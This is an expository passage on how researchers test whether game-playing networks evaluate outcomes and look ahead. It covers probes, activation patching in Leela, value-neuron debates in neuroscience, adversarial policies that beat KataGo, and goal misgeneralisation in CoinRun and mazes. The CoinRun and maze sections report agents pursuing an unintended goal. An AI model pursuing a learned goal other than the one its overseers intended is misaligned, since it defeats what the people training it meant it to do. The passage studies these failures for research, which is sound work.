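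A probe can succeed by coincidence when the data come in sequences. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined evidence that neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure, represent action values. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and compared them with the action values of an unrelated simulated learner. The standard method classed 42 per cent of these neurons as representing an action value, the same share that it detected among simulated neurons that really did. It also classed 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as representing action values, although the values again came from the unrelated simulation.

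The method failed because it treated every trial as independent evidence. Values change slowly as an animal learns, and firing rates drift slowly for many reasons, so the two can easily correlate over a session. Doubling the length of the experiment did not help. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared each neuron's firing with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. In recordings from rats, this reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent. The stricter test is less sensitive, but in their simulation it still detected 29 per cent of the genuine value neurons. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* later defended the existence of such neurons. Its data included recordings from monkeys whose options changed in value at random from trial to trial, which removes the problem.

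Successive positions in a chess game, or steps through a maze, are related in the same way. A probe's training and test positions should therefore come from different games, and the researcher can repeat Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's check by pairing the activations from one game with the values from another.

A probe for value may also be detecting the policy. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that directly adjusted its probability of choosing each action, without computing values. The standard method classified 38 per cent of the neurons that represented this probability as action-value neurons. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, note that if four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. In the two-room problem, we could distinguish value from policy by adding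 10 to both rewards. The value of each action should rise, but the preference for turning left should stay the same.

**Sensitivity to outcomes.** In the two-room problem, the corridors and doors look the same after room X loses its reward, so a code for appearance should not change, but an ordering of the rooms should reverse. Repainting the rooms should change the appearance code and leave the ordering as it was. A network could pass this test falsely if it learns that room X is empty from a sign with a zero on it, because a probe may detect the zero rather than what it implies about the room. A good control is to put the same sign on a room that neither door leads to, which should not change the probe's reading for the left turn.

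Changing a reward also changes things other than value. Hayden and Niv list surprise, attention and the vigour of movement among the quantities that vary with value in animals. Testing gains as well as losses makes some of these easy to separate from value. An agent should be surprised both when a reward disappears and when it doubles, but only the doubling should raise the value of the room.

One test is whether altering the network's represented values changes the agent's choice in the predicted direction. Suppose room X is behind the left door and room Y is behind the right, and a researcher raises the represented value of Y above that of X. The agent should turn right. If the rooms are swapped, the same alteration should make it turn left. Checking both layouts is more demanding than checking only that behaviour changes, and it guards against a common false pass, in which the alteration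 makes the agent turn right in either layout by pushing the output towards "right" without affecting any evaluation.

The controls must be the same size as the change being tested, because a large enough change to the activations will alter almost any network's output. A researcher can add random directions of the same length, and directions that encode something irrelevant but equally easy to decode, such as the colour of the walls. If these change the network's choice as often as the proposed value direction does, the effect is only weak evidence that the direction represents value.

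An alteration can also work through a route the network does not normally use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a debate over interventions that may activate such "dormant pathways". The network then responds as predicted, even though its ordinary choices depend on something else. One way to check for this is to remove the supposed value code. If the agent still responds correctly when a reward changes, the code was not necessary for its choices, although the network may have switched to a backup.

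An evaluator has to put alternatives on one scale to compare them, so it should represent their values in a shared code. A probe trained to read the value of room X should then also work for room Y, and for rooms that were not in its training data.

A linear probe fitted to all the rooms at once can reproduce their correct value order perfectly even if the network represents only which room is which. If each of n rooms has its own pattern of activity, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, the probe can assign the rooms any n numbers, so the order can come entirely from the labels. Researchers can detect this by shuffling the values among the rooms and refitting the probe, or by testing it on new rooms. In the shuffled case, the probe will fit the false order just as well as the correct one.

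### The dispute over value neurons

Neuroscientists have argued for two decades about activity that clearly correlates with value in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between goods. The activity of some neurons followed the value of the goods on offer or of the one the monkey chose, regardless of which good was on the left and which movement the monkey had to make. This rules out one of the simplest alternative explanations, that the neurons were preparing the movement.

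Hayden and Niv accept that such correlations exist but doubt that the neurons encode value, partly because the responses often depend on what else is available. In a 1999 experiment they discuss, neurons responded to the same option weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. The neurons could still encode value if they rescale it to fit the options on offer, since their range of firing rates is limited. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that the activity reflects a preference, which is the result of a comparison. If so, the activity cannot also be the input to that comparison, and the input must come from something else.

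They also argue that good choices do not require values. Honeybees choose new nest sites well, although each scout checks only three or four of roughly 20 relevant features and judges those poorly. The scouts' signals correlate with the quality of a site, but the decision comes mostly from groups of scouts competing to attract followers. A researcher who recorded only the signals might mistake them for an evaluation of the site.

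In another experiment they describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. Later, the participants had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to pick the punishing option. This is hard to explain if they had learned the value of each option, but makes sense if they had learned to favour one option and avoid the other within each pair.

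Stimulation experiments provide stronger evidence for value than recordings do. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation raised the value that monkeys placed on individual offers and biased their choices predictably, while a stronger current made the choices more variable. To distinguish these effects, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, model the choice between quantities q of two juices, A and B. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, their model is

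P(choose B) = Φ( η [ log(q_B/q_A) − log ρ ] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, ρ is how many drops of B are worth one drop of A, and η measures how consistently the monkey chooses. If ρ is 2 and η is 4, a monkey takes three drops of B over one of A about 95 per cent of the time. Raising ρ to 3 reduces this to 50 per cent, because the offers are now equally good. Keeping ρ at 2 and halving η reduces it to 79 per cent, but the monkey is still indifferent between two drops of B and one of A. A change in ρ means the relative value of the juices has shifted, whereas a fall in η could come from interference with the comparison or from general disruption.

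Ballesta and colleagues then used even weaker currents while the monkeys saw two offers one after the other. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the two, lowered η and left ρ essentially unchanged. Stimulation during the first offer did not lower η. Errors and response times stayed the same, and the monkeys did not start repeating their last choice or favouring one side, which is evidence against general disruption. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region takes part in comparing values.

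Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex has produced less consistent results. Ballesta and colleagues recount that in mice, this made choices more variable because the animals reverted to stereotyped behaviour. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the medial part in rats had no effect. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other brain regions also represent value and influence choices when researchers manipulate them. If removing one value code doesn't disrupt behaviour, that may therefore only mean that there are others.

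Hayden and Niv propose a test that, if passed, would be strong evidence that neurons encode value. Researchers had used the activity of a monkey's neurons to tell which of four amounts of juice it was about to be offered. But each amount had its own familiar pictures, so the neurons might have represented the pictures or the outcomes as separate items. Hayden and Niv suggest offering two pictures together that each promise 0.05 millilitres. If the neurons encode value, they should respond to this new combination as they do to one picture that promises 0.10. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this.

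The equivalent test is easy to run on a network. A room with two rewards of 5 should get the same reading as a room with one reward of 10, even if the network has never seen a room with two rewards. The readings don't need to be proportional to value, because the two outcomes should be equally good on any scale. This matters because Hayden and Niv argue against value defined as a quantity on a single scale that applies to every kind of good, and an agent can rank the outcomes in front of it without such a scale. But their objections to calling a correlate of choice a value also apply to outcome orderings.

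Another of their objections is that neuroscientists infer how much a monkey values an option from its choices, so they have no independent standard for separating value from preference. This is less of a problem for game-playing networks. In chess, researchers can use another program to calculate a move's winning chances, then look for positions where the network represents those chances correctly but prefers a different move. For a language model's preferences, there is often no such standard.

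### Several explanations for the same network

Even if a network meets all four criteria, more than one account of how it works might still fit. In the two-room problem, for example, if the rewards are never equal, the agent should turn left when exactly one of two statements is true (the XOR function): "room X is better" and "the doors are swapped". A network could compute this by checking whether left leads to X and X is better, or left leads to Y and Y is better. It could also check that at least one of the two statements is true and that they are not both true. Both methods always give the correct turn, but only the first has intermediate steps that describe possible futures.

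Méloux and colleagues trained a small network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and searched exhaustively for explanations of how it worked. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement them. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether. In each case, replacing the activations that supposedly stored an intermediate result always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Such a result is therefore good evidence that the activations matter, but another description of what they represent may predict the same change.

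Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. These networks are tiny, and nobody can search a large one exhaustively. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

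This is less damaging to claims about evaluators than to claims about an exact circuit. Two explanations can differ on which neurons are involved and still both imply that the network ranks the rooms before it turns. If they differ on whether it ranks them, a researcher can look for a new situation in which they predict different choices. The two methods above produce the same choice in every case with two rooms, but only the one that represents where each door leads extends naturally to a third room. Méloux and colleagues found some support for training a network on more tasks: when they trained one on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four.

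## Behavioural evidence from game-playing agents

Chess programs traditionally became strong by searching, so a network that plays well without a search program might seem to have learned to search internally. The best-known example comes from Ruoss and colleagues, who took 10 million games from Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion action values. They then trained transformers, the largest with 270 million parameters in 16 layers, to predict these values from the position and the move. During play, a short program picks the legal move with the highest predicted value.

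The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. When the network scored its top five moves all above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. This happened only in positions that were already winning, so it doesn't explain how the network reached them. The network also got every move right in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorised positions cannot explain the result.

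That leaves two explanations. The network may have learned to estimate winning chances from patterns on the board. Stockfish's values already include the results of its search, so a network that imitates them closely can play as if it had searched. Alternatively, the network's layers may follow some continuations internally before producing a value. Training penalises only wrong predictions, and either method could make accurate ones. The network's output ranks the moves in both cases because Ruoss and colleagues trained it to, but how it arrives at the ranking remains open.

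A comparison of training targets does not settle this. Ruoss and colleagues ran the comparison with smaller networks and a million games. The network trained on action values solved 83.3 per cent of puzzles, against 77.5 per cent for one trained on state values and 65.7 per cent for one trained to copy Stockfish's best move. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the action-value network had about 30 times as much data. With equal data, the two value networks played about equally well, roughly 250 rating points above the copying network. This remaining gap is only weak evidence that representing values helps a network play, because the copying network learned from the best moves alone.

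Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, since a deeper network could carry out more steps of a search. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7, 40.5, 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of puzzles respectively. The jump from four to eight layers fits internal look-ahead, but extra layers also let a network recognise more complicated patterns. The two-layer network's higher score than the four-layer one is hard to explain if each layer adds a step of look-ahead.

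The failures are more informative. Strong players who studied the network's games found that, in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder explained the result. In one game its bishop captured a pawn on h3, and it lost the bishop when the opponent replied by moving a pawn to g4. A full search of the next three moves would have found this. The network therefore does not reliably perform even a short exhaustive search, although it could still look ahead along a few promising lines and miss others. Some other failures are not evidence about search. For example, the network cannot avoid a draw by repetition because its input leaves out earlier positions.

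### Unfamiliar positions and a new aim

If a network relies on rules of thumb that suit ordinary games, it should play worse in positions that never occur in them. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves. They first removed from the training data every position that only pawn promotion can produce, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network still matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent on ordinary puzzles.

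The network did much worse on invented boards with up to 4 rooks and 15 knights. Its moves there were legal 90.2 per cent of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 per cent of the time. Its knowledge of how pieces move apparently carried over better than its knowledge of which moves are good. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a side with 15 knights has many good moves and could play well without matching Stockfish.

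Whole games give a clearer comparison. In tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network of Mészáros and colleagues placed third in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rows. Its Lichess rating, however, was about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches as before. The smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960, where it played against programs. These drops suggest that the networks rely heavily on familiar patterns, but those patterns could either guide move choice directly or provide the values for a short look-ahead.

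Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. This resembles a revaluation test because it changes which outcome is good for Black. The network came last in the tournament, but its input did not include the new aim, so even a network that evaluated futures perfectly by the standard of ordinary chess might have done badly. The network won more games as Black than as White, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually also a good idea in ordinary chess.

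### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

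Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents find coins anywhere.

The original agent may not have ignored the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and their agent hit the coin slightly more often than that. However, *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar difference of 3.63 per cent and suggests that it could come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

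The agent's behaviour does not show that it wanted to reach the right end. It might have predicted where its actions would lead and preferred positions further to the right, in which case it had an internal objective that differed from the reward. But it might also have followed a rule of going right and jumping when something was in the way. Either kind of agent would get past new obstacles and miss the coin. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

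Langosco and colleagues did rule out one possible goal. Their training method uses a value head to help train the policy, and this value head assigned high values to states near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. An agent trying to reach the states with the highest values should have stopped at the wall, so the behaviour fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". The result also shows that a value head can rank states differently from the policy trained with it, so researchers cannot simply read an agent's preferences from its value head.

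A level in which the agent must first go left to reach the right end would test the simplest version of the rule. Mazes contain many such detours. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and in new mazes it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The rule "go up and right" cannot explain this, but a more elaborate learned procedure for getting through mazes could.

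Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training may leave such a mistake in place. Suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in a fraction α of the training levels, and the most an agent can earn in any level is 1. Correcting an agent that always goes to the corner can then raise its average reward by at most α, which is very little if α is 0.01. In their own mazes, agents kept going to the corner until α was about 0.1. When the researchers instead concentrated training on the levels where an agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward, an α of 0.01 was enough to correct the mistake.

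They also tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. As α rose, agents succeeded for a growing share of the positions. Agents with a single goal, either the cheese or the corner, should not show these intermediate success rates. The agents may have learned several rules that applied in different parts of the maze, or they may have valued both places and weighed each against its distance. The second explanation would involve an outcome ordering, but the success rates fit both.

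### Confident mistakes in Go

Go programs make mistakes as odd as those of CoinRun agents, even though we know they evaluate outcomes. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses its moves by tree search, using the estimates of its value head. CoinRun agents are simple and might not evaluate outcomes, but their odd behaviour isn't enough to show this.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group. One member of the team learned the strategy from game records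 and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's value head typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Search helps only when it reaches positions that the value head judges correctly, and in these games those positions may come only just before the capture. This explains why more search made the opponent win less often but did not stop it from winning.

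KataGo's developer proposed that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups because the network's convolutional design combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a strong Go program based on a transformer, which can combine information from anywhere on the board. A retrained opponent still beat it in 78 per cent of games. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, although the network could still rely on a faulty rule. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against itself and so never plays an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

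More training on ring-shaped groups has not solved the problem. After KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, the original opponent almost always lost. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with changes in its size or in the stones inside it that made little difference to human players. The defenders had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what the rings have in common.

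KataGo's search, like most, relies on learned value estimates, which can be wrong with high confidence about a whole class of positions. A strange blunder by another network is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an evaluator.

### Foraging and implicit planning

Board games show the whole position, so a player needs little memory. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent networks in ForageWorld, where the agent sees only 9 by 11 squares of a 96 by 96 grid at a time. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and patches of food run out and slowly refill. Each episode takes place in a new arena. The agents received no model of the environment and no reward for exploring, but they learned to explore in loops around their starting point and then travel more directly between patches they had found.

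Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' patch choices 50 steps before each meal. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met more predators. The fitted weights look like a value function, but nothing in the network has to correspond to them, as with utilities fitted to choices. A rule such as "return to the nearest remembered patch" would also tend to favour recently visited ones.

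Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore looked inside the network and found that a linear probe could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. They interpret this as implicit planning. However, they had also trained the agents to report their current position relative to the start, and without this extra objective the probe did no better than chance. An agent that follows a regular route also has a predictable future position, whether or not it represents a plan. A stronger control would compare the probe's predictions with predictions based on the agent's current position and recent movements.

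In a later article of the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that implicit planning is hard to identify from behaviour alone. An agent walking towards food may have planned its route, may be deciding at each step, or may be following a simple heuristic.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between types of agent. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues that a learned model of the environment helps an agent leave a patch close to the best time, because the agent can anticipate that the food will run out. But biologists have long known that a forager can do well in many such tasks by following a simple rule, which is to leave when the patch's yield falls to the average for the area. An agent could follow this rule without representing the future.

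### What behaviour can rule out

Langosco and colleagues tried a formal method for telling from behaviour alone whether an agent pursues a goal. It compares two explanations of a path τ. The first averages over possible goals and gives the probability that an agent pursuing one of them would take this path. The second averages over policies that need not have any goal. If both start out equally likely, then

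P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / ( p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ) )

Researchers moved the goal in a small gridworld and generated a path that led efficiently to its old location. A method for detecting goal-directed behaviour gave a probability of 0.9999 that this path came from a goal-directed agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The method therefore distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. But a lookup table that listed the best move towards the old location from every square would produce the same path and get the same probability.

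Behaviour can rule out any explanation specific enough to make a wrong prediction, such as memorised chess positions, a reliable three-move search, or an attraction to the wall in CoinRun. It can also show that extra thinking time improves play, as it does in Sokoban, but not whether the agent uses that time to compare outcomes. The explanation that "the network uses heuristics" is much harder to rule out because the heuristics are unspecified.

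## Chess and Go networks: decoding and altering representations of future moves

Several researchers have looked for representations of future moves in the activations of chess networks, because behaviour alone cannot show whether a network works through future moves or recognises patterns. Most of them study the network from Leela, the strongest neural-network chess engine, without its tree search.

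### What Leela's two outputs learn

Leela's policy head scores each move using the final activation vectors of just two of the 64 squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). The value head combines all 64 vectors and outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the side to move.

Both heads learn from games that the engine plays against itself with tree search. At each position in the tree, the search explores the move with the highest

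Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here N is the number of visits to the move so far, and ΣN is the total for all moves. Q is the average value, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, of the positions the search has reached through the move. P is the probability the policy head gave the move before the search, and c sets how much P counts. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits. A move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.2 and 80 visits scores 0.31, while one with P = 0.02, Q = 0.5 and 4 visits scores 0.56. The search visits the second move next, and keeps returning to it if its value stays high. A strong move can therefore get most of the visits even if the policy head gave it a low probability.

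The policy head learns to predict each move's share of the search visits. The value head learns to predict the result of the game, so it ranks positions by design. It is an open question whether the policy head also relies on estimates of where each move leads. Strong play alone does not show that it does, because its training target already contains the results of a search, as did the Stockfish values used to train the networks of Ruoss and colleagues.

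### Choosing the positions

Jenner and colleagues expected to find look-ahead mainly in positions where simple heuristics fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. To represent simple heuristics, they used a small chess network with 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if, for each of the player's moves in the best line, the small network assigned a probability of at most 10 per cent and Leela assigned at least 50 per cent. The small network also had to assign the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that there was one clear line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent.

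Activation patching also needs a second, slightly different board for each puzzle. The difference should matter to a player who looks ahead but not to one who relies on simple patterns. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the boards on which Leela's probability for the original move fell below 10 per cent while the small network's probability for it hardly fell. From these, they chose the board that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

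### Traces of the third move

They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, the altered square, h6, matters most in the early layers, because it is the only place where the two boards differ. The knight's target square, g6, matters most in the late layers, because the policy head reads the move from there. In the middle layers, the third move's target square, h4, matters most.

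The same pattern held across the puzzles. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. As a demanding baseline, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that remained after excluding the third move's target, the first move's target and the altered square. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

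Information about the third move has to reach the first move's square to affect the choice. Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, often carries it there. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, and the network has about 1.5 million in total. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first move's lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so the network probably has other routes too.

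Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow how particular pieces move. "Rook heads", for example, connect squares that a rook could move between. If the third move brings a rook to h4, these heads could help Leela work out what the rook would attack from there. To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. They used puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so that the move's consequences still mattered. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This suggests that Leela has at least part of a transition model, since it seems to use what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

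Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move's target square. It compares the activation vector h₁ at the first move's target square with the vector h_y at every square y:

score(y) = h_yᵀ M h₁

The probe learns the matrix M and predicts the square with the highest score. It was right in 92 per cent of puzzles when applied after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same type of probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The low accuracy on the untrained copy shows that the probe does not work out the move by itself.

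In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the probe's result would be hard to interpret on its own. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes. The team had no result in which adding a probe's vectors made Leela switch to a different move that they had chosen. The causal evidence therefore comes from patching and ablation.

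That evidence is uneven. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. When the first two moves land on different squares, the effects are weaker, and the single link in L12H12 matters less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner also told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect.

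### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz investigated this unevenness by grouping puzzles according to which moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the player then moves a piece to another square, especially if this gives checkmate. Another head, L12H17, has a similar role in longer lines that do not end in checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

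Cruz also extended the analysis to lines of five and seven moves. Probes became less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they were only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. L12H12 seems to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths, as we would expect if it had learned a general way to look ahead. But the mechanism might instead detect a common tactical pattern, and Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

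Search requires comparing several lines, so Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers both lines.

The result shows that the score of each first move depends on its own continuation. However, because the probabilities must sum to 1, anything that lowers B's score makes A more likely, even if the network never compares the two lines. Cruz also found that L12H12 carries information within each line but not between them. Leela may therefore score each first move by its continuation and compare the moves only in the final softmax. This would still order actions by their futures, provided the scores reflect how good those futures are.

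Jenner described an unpublished test of this to Filan. In a few puzzles, either of two first moves led to a similar checkmate. When the team intervened on one of the moves, Leela's evaluation of the position stayed high, but when they intervened on both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner compares this to a logical "or" or a maximum. A maximum is what we would expect from an evaluator that assumes the best available move:

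V(s) = max( Q(s, A), Q(s, B) )

The test, however, concerns the value head's output rather than the choice of move. Jenner and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that their main results also hold for the value head, probably because the policy and value heads share the same layers. Future moves therefore seem to inform Leela's estimate of a position as well as its policy.

None of these experiments shows the order in which Leela computes its move. As Jenner explained, the network might work backward from a checkmate it could give to a move that prepares it, or forward from several possible moves, evaluating each by what could follow. Only the second method has to rank alternatives, because the first needs to identify just one good outcome and a way to reach it.

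### Concepts, ladders and missing boards

Other studies have looked for the knowledge needed to evaluate a position. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to read human chess concepts from AlphaZero, the system Leela's design is based on. They took the concepts from the handwritten evaluation in an old version of Stockfish, including terms such as material, king safety and threats, as well as the total score for the position. A successful probe for the total score would reveal little about the policy, because AlphaZero, like Leela, also has a value output, which needs this information whether or not the policy uses it.

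Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used 10,000 Go games annotated by people. They predicted from a network's activations whether a comment on the position would mention terms such as atari, a threat to capture stones on the next move. This worked both for a policy network trained to imitate players and for one trained by reinforcement learning. A network can therefore acquire such concepts just by copying moves, so finding them is weak evidence that it ranks outcomes.

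A Go position called a ladder offers a more direct test of look-ahead. One player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, which flees diagonally across the board. The group usually escapes if it reaches a friendly stone and is captured if it reaches the edge first. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) found that a very small subset of the components of Leela Zero, a Go network, is causally responsible for how it judges ladders. A ladder can take dozens of moves to play out, but a network could judge many ladders by checking whether a friendly stone lies on the diagonal. Du's result shows which components are responsible, but not whether the network uses this shortcut or works through the moves. If it uses the shortcut, it represents how a sequence will end without representing the moves in between.

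Wichers (2024), in *Visualizing neural network planning*, tried to recover whole future positions. The method trains a decoder to reconstruct the current position from a network's activations, then applies it to other layers, where future positions might appear. It worked on a small network trained on the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. The decoded grids resembled the true intermediate states. On an AlphaZero-style chess network, however, the decoder often produced the current position with a few pieces added or removed, seemingly at random. Wichers found no evidence of planning but suspects that networks plan with more abstract representations than the method can decode. Jenner and colleagues' results support this explanation, since Leela seems to store a future move on its target square and may never represent a complete future board. The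 null result is therefore stronger evidence against planning with complete future boards than against look-ahead in general.

### Forgotten puzzles

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek tested whether Leela plays the best move when it finds that move by looking ahead. They adapted the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The technique sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the policy head.

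Leela's move choices become stronger in later layers. In a tournament between the layers, layer 5 earned a rating of 993, layer 10 earned 1082, the second-last layer 1670 and the full network 2268. Leela also changes the order of the moves a great deal across layers, rather than settling on a ranking early and then refining it. Kendall's tau between a layer's ranking and the final one stays low through the middle layers and rises sharply only towards the end.

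As a result, the solution to a puzzle can rank first in a late layer but not in the final output. In one puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and then give checkmate with a rook on a1. The sacrifice has a probability of 57 per cent in the second-last layer but only 36.0 per cent in the final output, just below a quiet pawn move to b5 at 36.1 per cent. The value head puts Black's chance of winning at 99.3 per cent after the sacrifice and 0.2 per cent after the pawn move.

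Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them with filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. The correct first move had to be the top choice in some earlier layer but not in the final output. Leela also had to find the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent.

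The network still seems to use look-ahead in these puzzles. The third move's target square has an unusually large effect, and cutting the link in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. Probes identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

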